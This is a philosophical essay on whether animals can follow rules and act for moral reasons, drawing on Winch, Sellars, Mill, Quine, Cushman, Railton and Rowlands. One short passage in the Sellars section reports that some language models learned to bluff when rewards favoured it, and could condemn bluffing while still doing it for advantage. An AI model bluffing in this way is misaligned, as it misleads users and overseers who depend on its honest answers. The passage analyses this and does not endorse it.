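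None of this separates dogs from people. A mother can tell her daughter not to hit her brother "even when I'm not looking", which rules out in one sentence the possibility that hitting is forbidden only while she is watching. A dog's owner could rule out the same possibility only by hiding. This is a large practical advantage, but the girl also learned what "even when" and "hit" mean from a finite number of examples, so the sceptic can raise the same doubt about those words. If Kripke's argument shows that the dog follows no rule, it shows the same about the girl, her mother and Winch's pupil. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". Anyone who wants to deny rule-following only to the dog has to find a difference between dogs and people that the sceptic's argument doesn't supply.

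### When only the trainer knows the rule

Wilfrid Sellars, another American philosopher, offers such a difference in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974). He describes a kind of behaviour, which he calls pattern-governed, that lies between fitting a rule by accident and following it. A creature shows a pattern because something has reinforced the behaviour that fits it and extinguished the behaviour that doesn't. The creature doesn't intend to produce the pattern. Natural selection can work like this, and Sellars gives the so-called language of bees as an analogy.

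Trainers can condition behaviour on purpose, and then a rule that the trainee has never grasped helps to explain the behaviour. The trainers reason that trainees ought to behave in a certain way, and that they themselves ought to do whatever is likely to bring this about. Sellars therefore distinguishes rules about how things ought to be from rules about what somebody ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour, and its maker ought to build it so that it does, but the clock has no duties. Similarly, trainees conform to the first sort of rule because their trainers obey the second.

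According to Sellars, a child learning to speak begins by making noises that merely sound like words. Her parents, who know how the words work, encourage some combinations and discourage others. Much of what she learns is what not to say, for example that it is both raining and not raining. Eventually she can also talk about talking, and so criticize other speakers and herself. Sellars then counts her as a full member of the linguistic community, because she can train herself.

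Winch used "knowing how to go on" to separate the pupil from the dog, but Sellars includes it in pattern-governed behaviour. If Sellars is right, a learner can extend a pattern correctly to new cases without grasping the rule behind it. Adults show pattern-governed behaviour too. Someone who looks at a tomato and thinks "this is red" isn't obeying an instruction to think so. Similarly, an adult who sees a man kick a dog and immediately thinks it is wrong may be showing a trained pattern. Unlike Winch's dog, she can also ask whether her reaction was correct.

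The dog with the sugar fits Sellars's category, and so do Solomon's puppies, since Solomon had decided which food they were to refuse and enforced that choice with a newspaper. Korsgaard's puppy learned to avoid porcupines by running into one, so its behaviour was reinforced without a trainer's rule. Language models are a mixed case. Developers who write down the values they want and reward answers that fit them are trainers in Sellars's sense, but much of a model's behaviour comes from predicting text by people who weren't trying to train anything. When the rewards favour bluffing, as some of Bottman and Oblomkov's did, the model acquires a pattern that no developer would say ought to exist.

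Unlike a dog, a language model can also write criticism of its own answers. Sellars thinks children acquire this ability through training, so it would not be an objection that the model did too. But the criticism matters only if it affects what the model does. A model that condemns bluffing when asked about it, but bluffs whenever bluffing is to its advantage, has learned two patterns, and the first does not yet govern the second.

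### Objections to Winch

Winch's argument about the dog is part of a larger theory that rules govern all meaningful behaviour. Colwyn Williamson's *Following a Rule* (1989) attacks the whole strategy. As he reconstructs it, Winch first tries to show that all such behaviour is rule-governed, and then that following a rule necessarily involves matters for reflection. Williamson thinks this method can yield only empty conclusions. In a passage that Callahan quotes, he says that if he is following rules when he smokes his pipe or looks for a lost sock, somebody should be able to specify them. Alasdair MacIntyre had made a similar complaint by asking, "Is there a wrong way of going for a walk?"

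A defender of Winch could say that there is a wrong way to go for a walk, since someone who sits on a bench all afternoon hasn't gone for one. But that person would be wrong only if he called it a walk, because there was nothing wrong with sitting on the bench. The objection therefore seems to succeed against the general theory. It is less helpful in the case of the dog, because stealing and breaking a promise are unlike strolling. Nobody can understand what a promise is without understanding that it can be broken. Winch can thus give up rules for walks and socks and still say that honesty requires a grasp of right and wrong ways to act. Philip Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, likewise finds Winch's claims about understanding individuals persuasive, but considers none of his claims about society well established.

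Callahan's complaint is more damaging. He calls Winch's claim about the dog "sheer assertion" and says Winch assumes from the start that animals are mechanisms. He cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who pointed out that Pavlov's dogs didn't snap at the bell as if it were food. They had learned to expect food, and expecting something involves some understanding of the situation.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a conditioned dog understands nothing, but it doesn't show that the dog has a rule. An expectation can only be mistaken about what will happen. If a dog expects a blow for taking meat and no blow comes, it was wrong about its owner, but it has no reason to think it was wrong to take the meat. For someone who accepts a rule against taking the meat, taking it is a mistake whether or not a blow follows. Winch needs the dog to lack this second idea of a mistake.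 He may well be right that the dog lacks it, but he describes how people talk about tricks and offers no evidence about dogs.

Callahan also mentions flocking birds, which no human trained but whose movements fit simple rules such as keeping a constant distance from one's neighbour. Observers can therefore find rules in animal behaviour that have nothing to do with human purposes. Wittgenstein's distinction allows for this, since the birds might only be conforming to these rules rather than following them. Callahan's main point is that many of Winch's rules for human beings are of the same kind. An observer can abstract them from what people do, just as one can map a migration route even though the birds never used a map.

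If conditioning alone does not make a bird a rule-follower, it does not make a person one either. Both must show some sign of treating a departure from the pattern as a mistake, for example by correcting themselves or objecting when others do it. Observation can help settle whether any animals do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have claimed that some animals keep to rules in play, such as not being too rough. *In search of animal normativity*, by Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, proposes a framework for studying social norms in other species.

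Winch softened his position in a preface to the 1990 edition. He wrote that past experience can bear on present behaviour if the behaviour exemplifies rules or is "in relevant respects, analogous to behaviour which exemplifies rules". Callahan takes this to include any behaviour from which someone could abstract a rule, so the birds' behaviour would count and little of the original argument would remain. This reading seems too quick, because Winch could insist that an analogy is relevant only where there is a right and a wrong way of acting. But analogies come in degrees, so once Winch accepts them, he can no longer distinguish the pupil from the dog as firmly as he did in 1958.

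Winch's later work gives some support to the view that a dog can follow rules. In a 1981 essay, he discussed Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another person is an attitude towards a soul, not an opinion that the person has one. Someone who winces when a friend burns her hand hasn't first checked whether the friend meets the criteria for being in pain. On one later reading, people treat dogs in much the same way, and this undermines the claim that the trainer alone settles what counts as doing the same thing. For example, a girl throws a ball and her dog brings it back. One day the dog stops just out of reach and waits for her to chase it. She does, and chasing becomes part of the game, though neither of them had decided beforehand what would count as continuing it.

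The fetch example shows that a dog can help to shape an activity it shares with people, though not every trained dog does. An airport sniffer dog, for instance, isn't really enforcing customs law. Fetch is also an easy case, because it doesn't matter whether the dog broke the old rules or invented new ones. The difference matters a good deal when a dog bites a child, and families don't let their dogs change the rule against biting.

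### Whether a community could admit a dog or a machine

Kripke's solution to the paradox, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to ask when a community is entitled to say that someone follows a rule, rather than to look for a fact about the individual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of the community may say that a speaker means green by "green" if they observe in enough cases that her use agrees with theirs. The community's past verdicts are also finite, so a sceptic could ask which rule the community follows. Kripke describes the conditions under which people may talk of rules, and doesn't claim to have found a fact that answers this question.

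If agreement is enough for following a rule, there is no obvious reason to deny that a dog can follow one. A family could say that their dog follows the rule "do not take meat" if it leaves meat alone in enough of the situations where they think it should, and they could call a theft behind their backs a lapse. The case is stronger for a language model that calls an act wrong whenever most of its users would, since it agrees with them about many more kinds of act.

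But members of a community correct each other as well as agree, and a dog is nearly always the one corrected. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, argues that people came to follow rules as a by-product of three ordinary practices: becoming sensitive to instances of a property, acting jointly, and teaching and learning. A dog takes part in much of this, since it can learn to pick out a smell, plays fetch with people and learns from them, but it seldom teaches. Sellars would say that the family's corrections keep the dog's behaviour in line with a rule that only the family follows.

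A toddler who is scolded for hitting and later scolds her doll for hitting has gone a step further, since she is applying the standard to someone else, though she may not be able to state it. Hannah Ginsborg proposes a kind of normativity more basic than rules. For example, a child counting by twos might sense that 42 fits after 40 before she can say why. Korsgaard grants animals an automatic sense that some response is appropriate. If that sense extends to noticing that a response was inappropriate, and not merely that it had bad consequences, some animals may have the beginnings of the rule-following that Winch denied them.

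A community could therefore admit a dog or a machine, but only if the learner used the community's corrections to work out what the rule requires, even where nobody will check, and caught its own lapses. Winch gives no good reason to think that a learner that starts with conditioning could not do this, since children start there too. Admission would not guarantee that the learner knew right from wrong, since a community can teach its members to follow a mistaken rule, such as the one against writing with the left hand.

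## The view that humans also learn wrongness through reward and punishment

Children's moral learning also starts with conditioning, and some philosophers and psychologists think that all later moral learning works the same way. On this view, a woman's conviction that cruelty is wrong and a dog's reluctance to steal meat have the same kind of origin, and the woman has just learned more. Defenders of this view can accept that people follow rules, give reasons and feel guilty, but they have to explain how reward and punishment could lead to all this.

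### How a means becomes an end

One objection is that training gives the learner a selfish motive. A girl who doesn't hit her brother because she dreads a scolding is only looking after herself. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill answers this objection by comparing virtue with money. At first people want money only for what it will buy, but they associate it so closely with those things that many come to want it for its own sake. A miser, for example, would rather keep money than spend it. Mill thinks people can come to love virtue in the same way. They first behave well to gain pleasure or avoid pain, and eventually behaving well becomes part of their happiness.

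Later in the same chapter, Mill concludes that to give someone a will to do right, one must get him to associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain. Once the will is firm, he says, it no longer depends on the thought of either, because habit has replaced desire. Kant's reluctantly honest shopkeeper, who gets no pleasure from giving the right change, could have learned honesty this way.

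The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave a similar account a century later in *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), which begins with a dog that ignores a turnip behind a tree. The dog may not know the turnip is there, or it may not want one. An animal's behavior depends on both its beliefs and its values, and learning can change either. Alican (2021) explains in *Quine on Ethics* that Quine thought all values grow out of inborn likes and dislikes. When a learner finds that one sort of event tends to lead to another that she values, she gradually comes to value the first for itself. Quine called this the "transmutation of means into ends". For example, a boy who shares his sweets to please his father may come to like sharing.

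People could come to love gardening by the same process, so Quine needed some other way to pick out moral values. He thought they were distinctive because they were social. Some concern other people's satisfactions, and others concern the practices of one's group. He also allowed that some moral values might come from an innate sympathy, and that parents could instil others by precept, without any obvious reward or punishment. These concessions make his account more plausible than one that relies only on reward and punishment, but it then needs a separate explanation of how precepts instil values.

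### Skinner on obeying rules

The psychologist B. F. Skinner distinguished behaviour that consequences have shaped directly from behaviour that a stated rule governs. One of his examples compares a baseball player catching a ball with the commander of a ship recovering a satellite as it falls into the sea. Both must get underneath a falling object. The player has learned to do this by catching and missing many balls, and may be unable to explain it. The commander may never have recovered a satellite before, but can follow instructions that other people have worked out.

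Skinner thought that consequences also explain why anyone obeys instructions. A child who ignores "Don't touch the stove" gets burnt, while one who heeds it avoids the burn and may be praised. After many such experiences, she tends to do as she is told, so a new rule can change her behaviour the first time she hears it. She can also make up rules for herself, which helps when an act's consequences are too distant to shape her behaviour directly. A mother's "even when I'm not looking" works on her daughter because the girl has learned to heed what her mother says, so in Skinner's view reinforcement also produced her advantage over a dog.

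In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner applied this approach to moral language, suggesting that "You should tell the truth" means roughly that if you like other people's approval, you will get it by telling the truth. This is much harder to accept than his explanation of obedience, because it turns a moral claim into a prediction of how people will react. Grabarczyk (2004) considers Quine's behaviourism less strict than Skinner's, because Quine includes language and beliefs in his theory. A follower of Quine can therefore say that a child came to believe through praise that lying is wrong, without saying that her belief is about praise.

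### Values attached to acts and values worked out from outcomes

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) offers a more exact psychological theory of how training affects people's values. It applies to morality a distinction that computer scientists draw between two forms of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each act but no record of what the act leads to. A model-based learner stores a map of what leads to what and uses it to work out which act will have the best outcome.

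Experiments with rats can distinguish learning to value an act from learning to choose it for its expected outcome. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat until it has lost interest in food, and puts it back with the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, although it no longer wants the food, because it still attaches the value to pressing that it learned in training. Under other conditions rats behave as if they had worked out that pressing is now pointless. Cushman concludes that rats, like people, have both kinds of learning, so the ability to choose an act for its expected outcome does not separate people from animals.

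Model-free learning also gives Mill's idea a mathematical form. The learner treats the value of its next act as a reward or penalty, so values spread backwards to earlier acts. Suppose a girl raises her hand and then hits her brother, and that only the hitting brings a scolding, with a value of −1. If she corrects 30% of each error, hitting is worth −0.30 after the first scolding and −0.51 after the second. The second time she raises her hand, hitting is already worth −0.30, so raising her hand takes on 30% of that value, or −0.09. After the third time, raising her hand is worth −0.22, although nobody has scolded her for it.

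This differs slightly from what Mill described. If the scoldings stopped and she went on hitting, both values would drift back to zero. But someone who loves honesty for its own sake doesn't slowly lose interest in it when it stops being rewarded. To produce a person like that, training would have to change what she finds rewarding, so that lying itself felt bad. Cushman notes that rewards can in principle attach to acts as well as to outcomes, but the arithmetic doesn't explain how training would attach them to acts.

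Cushman's distinction explains why harmless imitations of violence make people uncomfortable. An actor who has to point a prop gun at a colleague and pull the trigger knows that nobody will get hurt, so she would have nothing to dislike if she valued acts only by their expected outcomes. But she will feel some reluctance if she has also attached a bad value to the act of shooting someone. Hardly anyone learns this value by shooting people. Cushman cites evidence that the values people attach to acts can also come from what they imagine, watch or hear about.

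He and three colleagues had tested this explanation in 2012. They asked people to pretend to attack, for example by shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table, and measured how much the blood vessels in the participants' extremities narrowed, a sign of aversion. The vessels narrowed more when people performed these acts than when they watched someone else do so or made similar movements that didn't look harmful. Watching had no more effect than the harmless-looking movements. If the participants had been reacting to the thought of a real injury, watching should have affected them too.

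The participants had presumably attached a bad value to the acts themselves, but they need not have thought the acts were wrong. They pulled the trigger, and most people would say there is nothing wrong with hitting a doll. Their aversion was thus similar to the puppies' aversion to horsemeat.

There is some evidence that such aversions also affect moral judgment. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, separated people's aversion to performing harmful acts from their aversion to seeing others suffer. According to Cushman, they asked participants, among other things, how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife and how upset they would be to see a footballer break his leg. Participants also judged dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Most people say no, although most would divert the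 trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. According to Ayars (2016), Cushman explains this as a conflict between the value people place on saving five lives and the bad value they attach to pushing. In line with this, the people most averse to performing harmful acts were the most likely to condemn sacrificing one person for several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Aversion to seeing injuries predicted these judgments weakly or not at all. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the aversion caused the judgments.

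### Learning which choices hurt a stranger

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) analysed 9,792 choices by 36 adults as they learned to avoid electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. In each round, a participant chose between two pictures, each of which led to one of two coloured zones about 70% of the time and to the other zone the rest of the time. The participant then chose between two more pictures, and this choice led to either a shock or no shock. The chances of a shock kept changing, so participants had to keep learning. At the end, the participants and the strangers received a tenth of the shocks that had built up for them.

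The unusual transitions show which kind of learning someone is using. Suppose a picture that usually leads to the blue zone happens to lead to the yellow zone, and a shock follows. A model-free learner will avoid that picture next time, because choosing it turned out badly. A model-based learner will choose it again, because it is the best way to stay out of the yellow zone.

Participants used both strategies. The researchers estimated a weight for each person, where 0 means purely model-free and 1 means purely model-based. The weight averaged 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting a stranger. The difference arose because people were more likely to abandon a choice after it had hurt the stranger, whichever zone it had led to. Neither strategy was better at avoiding shocks in this task. The researchers suggest that people may avoid harmful acts more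 automatically because not harming others is important in social life.

But the study doesn't show how anyone learns that harm is wrong. The participants were adults who already knew this and had to learn only which pictures led to shocks. Their moral judgments fit Cushman's theory only partly. People whose learning on others' behalf was more model-free were more opposed to harming some people to help others, as the theory predicts. But when participants rated the wrongness of 23 harmful acts, those who paid more attention to the victim's suffering, rather than to how unpleasant the act would be to perform, showed more signs of model-free learning.

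Later work has also made the main result less certain. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 92 adults earned rewards for themselves or for a stranger. They relied less on both kinds of learning when the stranger would benefit. The paper describes earlier results as mixed. People may learn differently when they might cause pain than when they might earn someone money, but comparing two studies that used different tasks can't show whether they do.

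*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) comes closer to showing that experience can change moral beliefs. In four experiments, 2,328 people faced 13 realistic dilemmas between obeying a moral rule and breaking it for an apparently greater good, and saw what happened after each decision. In one group, breaking the rule always turned out well, and in the other, obeying it did. In the first experiment, the share of people choosing to break the rule rose from 52% to 68% in the first group and fell from 56% to 44% in the second.

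Some participants seemed to have learned something general about how to make moral decisions. The lesson carried over to donations and to questions about sacrificing people for a greater good, even in what looked like an unrelated study about two hours later. The experimenters didn't praise or blame anyone. In their theory, the reward signal is the participant's own judgment of how good or bad the decision was, which depends partly on its consequences. A participant therefore had to regard some outcomes as bad before she could learn from them. The second experiment found no change in how people felt about harmless imitations of violence, so a few imagined cases may change a person's principles without changing her aversions.

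### Why learning from experience need not be blind

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, the American philosopher Peter Railton (2014) rejects the common assumption that a feeling produced by conditioning is a mere reflex, like the guilt the left-handed writer feels when she picks up her pen. He draws on research suggesting that the brain's emotional system learns flexibly and doesn't just respond automatically to triggers.

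Railton (2016) develops the argument in *Moral Learning*, starting from rats in mazes. A rat that has explored a maze has a map of it in its brain that doesn't depend on where the rat is standing. While the rat rests, activity in this map replays routes it has taken and puts together shortcuts it has never tried. Nobody rewarded the rat for those shortcuts, so what it learned from experience goes beyond the acts that experience reinforced.

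Railton thinks that children build similar maps of the people around them. A child who wants to know what others will do needs to understand what helps or hurts them, not just what they do for her. Even if she is an adult's current favourite, it helps her to know that the adult plays favourites, because favourites change. Some evidence suggests that babies evaluate acts in context. By eight months, they prefer a puppet that hinders another puppet if that puppet had hindered someone else. This would be hard to explain if they had simply attached a bad value to hindering.

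On Railton's account, a judgment made from a moral point of view is impartial, general and consistent, doesn't depend on anyone's authority, and guides what people think and do. It also treats harm and benefit to others as important in themselves. He argues that a good map of the social world already has many of these features. A learner who has such a map can respond to reasons in a straightforward sense. If she discovers that a joke she has always enjoyed humiliates somebody, her feelings about the joke can change even though nobody has punished her for telling it.

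The weakest part of this argument is the step from understanding harm to caring about it. A con artist also needs to know what other people feel, and he uses this knowledge to rob them. Railton is aware of this gap and cites evidence that at nine or ten months babies begin to respond to someone else's distress by attending to that person rather than mainly to their own upset. If that concern is already part of the learning process, the process can produce moral judgments, but then concern explains some of what Skinner attributed to approval.

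Other philosophers doubt that flexible learning makes moral feelings trustworthy. Greene (2017), replying to Railton, suggests that what people take to be the voice of duty may only reflect the limits of what emotional learning can compute. The feeling that one must not push the man in front of the trolley might be an example. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* also argues that philosophers who appeal to their intuitions still need to give some reason to trust them, however sophisticated the learning that produced them. Railton can accept both points, since even a good learner makes mistakes, but his view requires that further experience can correct those mistakes.

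### What a belief says and how someone acquired it

Suppose a boy learns his times tables because his teacher gives him gold stars. His belief that seven times eight is fifty-six is about numbers, not stars, and it stays true after the teacher stops giving them. Similarly, a girl whose mother scolds her for hitting her brother might learn that hitting is wrong, and what she learns might be about his pain rather than the scolding.

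This distinction helps those who trace morality back to reward and punishment answer the charge that they have reduced "wrong" to "punished". It also gives them a reason to abandon Skinner's translation of moral statements into forecasts of approval. A person can say without contradiction that everybody would approve of a lie and that telling it would still be wrong. The small children in the research that Dahl reviews seem to think about hitting in this way, so when they call it wrong, they can't mean that people would disapprove.

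But the distinction also weakens the argument that people and animals differ only in degree. If two learners can reach different beliefs from the same rewards, a shared history of reward and punishment doesn't show that they have learned the same thing. A parrot and a schoolboy might both learn to say "fifty-six" for a biscuit, but only the boy would have learned any arithmetic. Cushman's rats show that people and animals share ways of learning, but whether a scolded dog has any thought like the girl's depends on what else the dog can do with what it has learned.

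The origin of a belief can still give someone a reason to doubt it. In an earlier chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that early training can give almost anything the authority of conscience, however absurd or harmful. He thought that such artificial feelings tend to dissolve when educated people analyse them, unless some natural feeling supports them. If a woman realizes that she feels guilty about writing with her left hand only because a teacher used to slap it, she has no reason left to think it wrong. But she can still point out that hitting people hurts them, even if she first learned not to do it from being scolded.

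### People who condemn what their society rewards

In colonial New Jersey, a young Quaker named John Woolman wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because his employer told him to. He was uneasy, and told both his employer and the buyer that he thought slavery inconsistent with Christianity. Afterwards he refused to draw up such documents, although this meant losing fees and offending customers, and he spent much of his life trying to persuade other Quakers to free the people they enslaved. His beliefs are hard to explain if moral beliefs come from reward and punishment, because the people around him had mostly rewarded the opposite behaviour.

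One reply is that Woolman must have had other rewards, such as the approval of a few friends or the hope of heaven, and he may well have. But if any conduct can be explained by some hidden reward, the theory no longer predicts anything. A follower of Skinner would have to say in advance which rewards would produce someone like Woolman and which someone like his employer.

A more promising explanation is that Woolman applied an old lesson to a new case. His society punished people for beating or robbing their neighbours and taught children to treat others as they would wish to be treated, but it made an exception for slavery. Someone who had learned the general lesson could notice that the exception didn't fit. Some participants in Maier and colleagues' experiments also generalized, carrying a lesson from one dilemma to quite different ones, although the experimenters gave them a good deal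 of help. Railton thinks that this kind of learning can lead people to new moral ideas and sometimes change a society within a lifetime.

Korsgaard could answer that a person who notices such an inconsistency, and thinks she ought to remove it, meets the reflection condition. Defenders of the reward-and-punishment view can agree, and add that people learn to do this through reward and punishment too. Parents praise children for giving reasons and complain when children make unfair exceptions, so a child may come to examine her own conduct as others have examined it. This would explain how the habit of asking "But should I?" begins. But noticing that two beliefs are inconsistent doesn't settle which one to give up. A slaveholder could also have made his beliefs consistent by deciding that the golden rule was never meant to cover everyone.

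Something must have made Woolman give up the exception and keep the rule. Philosophers who follow Quine can't say that the facts alone proved the slaveholders wrong. Quine thought that scientists can test predictions against what happens in nature, whereas people can judge an act only by their moral standards. Owen Flanagan objected that the consequences of acts provide evidence in ethics too. Alican replies, in Quine's defence, that people need moral values to sort good consequences from bad ones. A slaveholder could see a family's grief at an auction as clearly as Woolman could, and consider it an acceptable consequence of the trade.

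The best remaining reply is that another person's suffering can itself be a punishment for whoever causes or watches it. Woolman would then have been learning from consequences, though not the ones his society had arranged. This explains how someone could learn that an act is wrong even when the public approves of it, but it relies on the innate sympathy that Quine mentioned only as a possibility. If people need such sympathy to learn that cruelty is wrong, then praise and blame alone are not enough to teach them, and an animal distressed by another's pain would start with some of the same advantage.

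## The view that animals can act for moral reasons without judging

Praise and blame alone can't make an animal feel distress at another's pain. The philosopher Mark Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, argues that this distress can do more than prepare an animal for moral training. If it moves the animal to help, the animal may already be acting for a moral reason, although it can't judge that helping is right or that hurting is wrong.

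Rowlands's main example is an elephant called Grace. When Eleanor, the matriarch of another family, was dying and could no longer stand, Grace lifted her to her feet and gently pushed her to make her walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace screamed, tried unsuccessfully to lift her, and stayed with her for an hour as it got dark. If a human did this, people would readily call it compassion. Rowlands argues only that the idea of a moral motive doesn't rule out Grace having had one. He regards what she actually felt as a question for research.

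### Motives that an animal cannot examine

Rowlands thinks that Grace could be a moral subject without being a moral agent; that is, she could act for a moral reason without being responsible for what she does. To show that having a motive differs from being responsible for it, he imagines that his wife has secretly hypnotized him to feel an irresistible urge to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud." The urge is his motive, but he deserves no praise for mopping.

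Most philosophers treat moral motives as an exception, and Rowlands reconstructs their reasoning as follows. A being that can't scrutinize its motives has no control over them, so it can't resist them. Since "ought" implies "can", it makes no sense to say that it ought to resist them. But a moral motive is one that a being ought to act on or resist, so a being that can't scrutinize its motives has no moral ones. Rowlands finds this reasoning behind both Aristotle's view and Korsgaard's. If it is right, Grace has no control over the feelings that move her.

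Rowlands tests the link between scrutiny and control with two characters. Myshkin, named after the character in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, hates suffering, delights in other people's happiness and spends his life helping them. He is incapable of asking whether his feelings are the right ones. Marlow, named after Joseph Conrad's narrator, does ask, and nearly always gets the right answer. Suppose that Marlow would approve of everything Myshkin feels and does. Someone might still object that Myshkin gets things right only by accident, so Rowlands adds a reliable mechanism in Myshkin's mind, which Myshkin can't observe, that gives him good reasons for his feelings and acts. Myshkin then lacks only awareness of those reasons and, supposedly, the control that comes with it.

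But Marlow's assessments have causes too. Some detail of his situation he has barely noticed may lead him to approve of an impulse he would condemn on another day. If Myshkin lacks control because his feelings are caused in this way, so does Marlow, and assessing his assessments would only raise the same problem again. Rowlands calls the belief that adding a layer of thought solves this problem the fallacy of the "miracle-of-the-meta" (quoted in Delon 2024, *Letting Animals Off the Hook*).

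This is a good argument that reflection isn't enough for control. Rowlands also wants to conclude that a moral motive doesn't require reflection, but he says only that his argument strongly suggests this. A Kantian could reply that reflection gives people partial control, just as proofreading usually reduces the mistakes in a text even though proofreaders make mistakes too. But chimpanzees can inhibit their impulses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so they also have some control. The Kantian would then have to explain why chimpanzees have too little control for any "ought" to apply to them.

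A follower of Sellars would object that only someone who takes part in the practice of giving reasons can have reasons. Grace can't say why she helped, so on this view her distress caused her behaviour but wasn't her reason for it. Rowlands replies that the appeal to practice is circular. A practice consists of actions, and the intention behind a movement determines which action it is. Intentions already have content, so the practice can't be what gives thoughts their content. If he is right, Grace could have had a reason even though nobody could ask her for it. But she might still lack any idea of a correct or incorrect way to act, as Winch thought his dog did.

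### How a feeling can track a moral claim

To explain what makes Grace's reason a moral one, Rowlands begins with a human emotion, indignation. Smith is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. His indignation can go wrong in two ways. Jones may not have seen him, so there was no snub. Or Jones may have snubbed him and been entitled to, because Smith had behaved unbearably when they last met. In that case Rowlands calls the indignation misguided. If it isn't misguided, then Jones was wrong to snub Smith, whether or not Smith ever thinks so.

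The philosopher Susana Monsó, in *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers*, quotes the definition that Rowlands builds on this. An emotion is morally laden if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a content, as Smith's indignation does.
2. There is a proposition *p* that expresses a moral claim.
3. If the emotion is not misguided, *p* is true.

In Grace's case, the emotion is distress at Eleanor's distress, and *p* is "this creature's distress is bad". Grace doesn't need to be able to think *p*. Her emotion tracks *p* in the sense that the emotion is appropriate only if *p* is true.

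Read literally, the third condition is too easy to meet. If *p* is "torture is wrong", which is true whatever anyone feels, then every emotion meets the condition, including a dog's excitement about a walk. Rowlands can exclude such cases because he also says that the truth of *p* makes sense of the emotion. The badness of Eleanor's suffering makes sense of Grace's distress, but the wrongness of torture doesn't make sense of the dog's excitement. Much of the theory therefore depends on the rather loose idea of making sense.

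According to Monsó, Rowlands counts an animal as a moral subject if it is sensitive to what makes situations good or bad, if people can assess this sensitivity as correct or incorrect, and if a reliable mechanism produces it. A dog that once pulled a drowning puppy ashore while chasing a stick would not qualify on the basis of that accidental rescue. A smoke alarm reliably detects something bad, but it would not qualify either because it has no feelings about the fire.

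The helper's distress must also be about the other animal. An animal might help only to stop a noise that upset it, as someone might switch off a neighbour's car alarm. Tom Sorell, a philosopher who is sceptical about moral behaviour in animals, says that acting morally means acting for certain kinds of reason, and that those reasons must produce the behaviour. Rowlands, in *Sorell vs Rowlands*, accepts this condition and thinks that some animals meet it. So they disagree largely about what motivates the animals, which argument alone can't settle.

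### Empathy without reading minds

Monsó argues that Grace could care about Eleanor's suffering without understanding that Eleanor had a mind. For the sake of argument, Monsó grants the view of Povinelli and other sceptics that animals are only "behaviour readers". A behaviour reader can sort what it observes into abstract categories. For example, a chimpanzee that sees pursed lips and bristling hair can recognize a threat and expect a charge. But it has no concept of anger, pain or anything else it can't observe.

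Such an animal could still catch another's distress, as one crying baby can start the rest of a nursery crying. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how it could give the animal a moral motive. The animal's feeling is about the other's distress because the mechanism behind the feeling responds to distress in others. If the same mechanism produces an urge to help, the animal helps because the other is in distress, though it has no concept of distress. Monsó also has to assume that suffering is bad, other things being equal, but few people would deny this.

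A motive like this would be limited. An animal moved by whimpering might try to help a loudspeaker that was playing whimpers and ignore a companion suffering in silence. People make both mistakes too, but they can learn that a quiet colleague is in pain and begin to care. An animal that only reads behaviour might learn new signs of distress, but it could not wonder whether a companion was hiding its distress.

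### Two ways of caring about right and wrong

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although he believes it is his duty to turn Jim in. He blames his failure to do so on weakness. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise anyway, because he responds to the facts that make helping Jim right, namely that Jim is a person and a friend. Philosophers call this caring about morality *de re*, which means caring about the facts that make an act right or wrong. Caring *de dicto* means caring about rightness or wrongness as such.

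How quality-of-will accounts of responsibility apply to animals depends on this distinction. On these accounts, which go back to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, people are responsible for an act if it expresses good will, ill will or indifference. If good will means caring about what makes acts right, an animal that helps another because the other is suffering may have good will and deserve some credit. If it meant wanting to do right as such, no animal without a concept of right could have it.

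*In Praise of Animals*, by Borchert and Dewey, argues that anyone who praises Huck should accept this. Their main example is Scarlett, a cat who rescued her five kittens from a burning building and was burned so badly that she couldn't open her eyes. In their view, someone deserves praise for a right act when the reasons that make it right also explain why they did it. The danger to the kittens seems both to make the rescue right and to explain why Scarlett did it. Arpaly disagrees because she thinks a dog's mind can't even track things like friendship or respect for persons. Borchert and Dewey reply that animals can at least track pain, and that any requirement strict enough to exclude all animals would threaten to exclude Huck too. People can earn praise for more kinds of act than a cat can, because they respond to more kinds of reason.

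Nobody witnessed Scarlett's rescue, and Borchert and Dewey use it as an illustration, not as evidence. They prefer an explanation in terms of reasons when it fits the evidence as well as a more mechanical one. A sceptic can prefer the mechanical one, so they haven't shown that Scarlett acted for a reason. They do show that people who admire Huck can't dismiss Scarlett just because she lacks moral concepts. Some philosophers don't admire Huck in this way. According to Delon, Johnson King thinks that Huck does the right thing by accident, because he doesn't understand how the facts that move him make his act right.

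### The dilemma about responsibility

Quality-of-will accounts of responsibility are a problem for Rowlands, who holds that animals can have moral motives but aren't morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wild chimpanzee called Duane, who tried to lead a female called Lola away from their group. When she didn't do what he wanted, he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries. Rowlands could say that Duane's motives were bad but that nobody should blame him for them. But if ill will or indifference is what makes people responsible for hurting others, it isn't obvious why Duane should escape blame.

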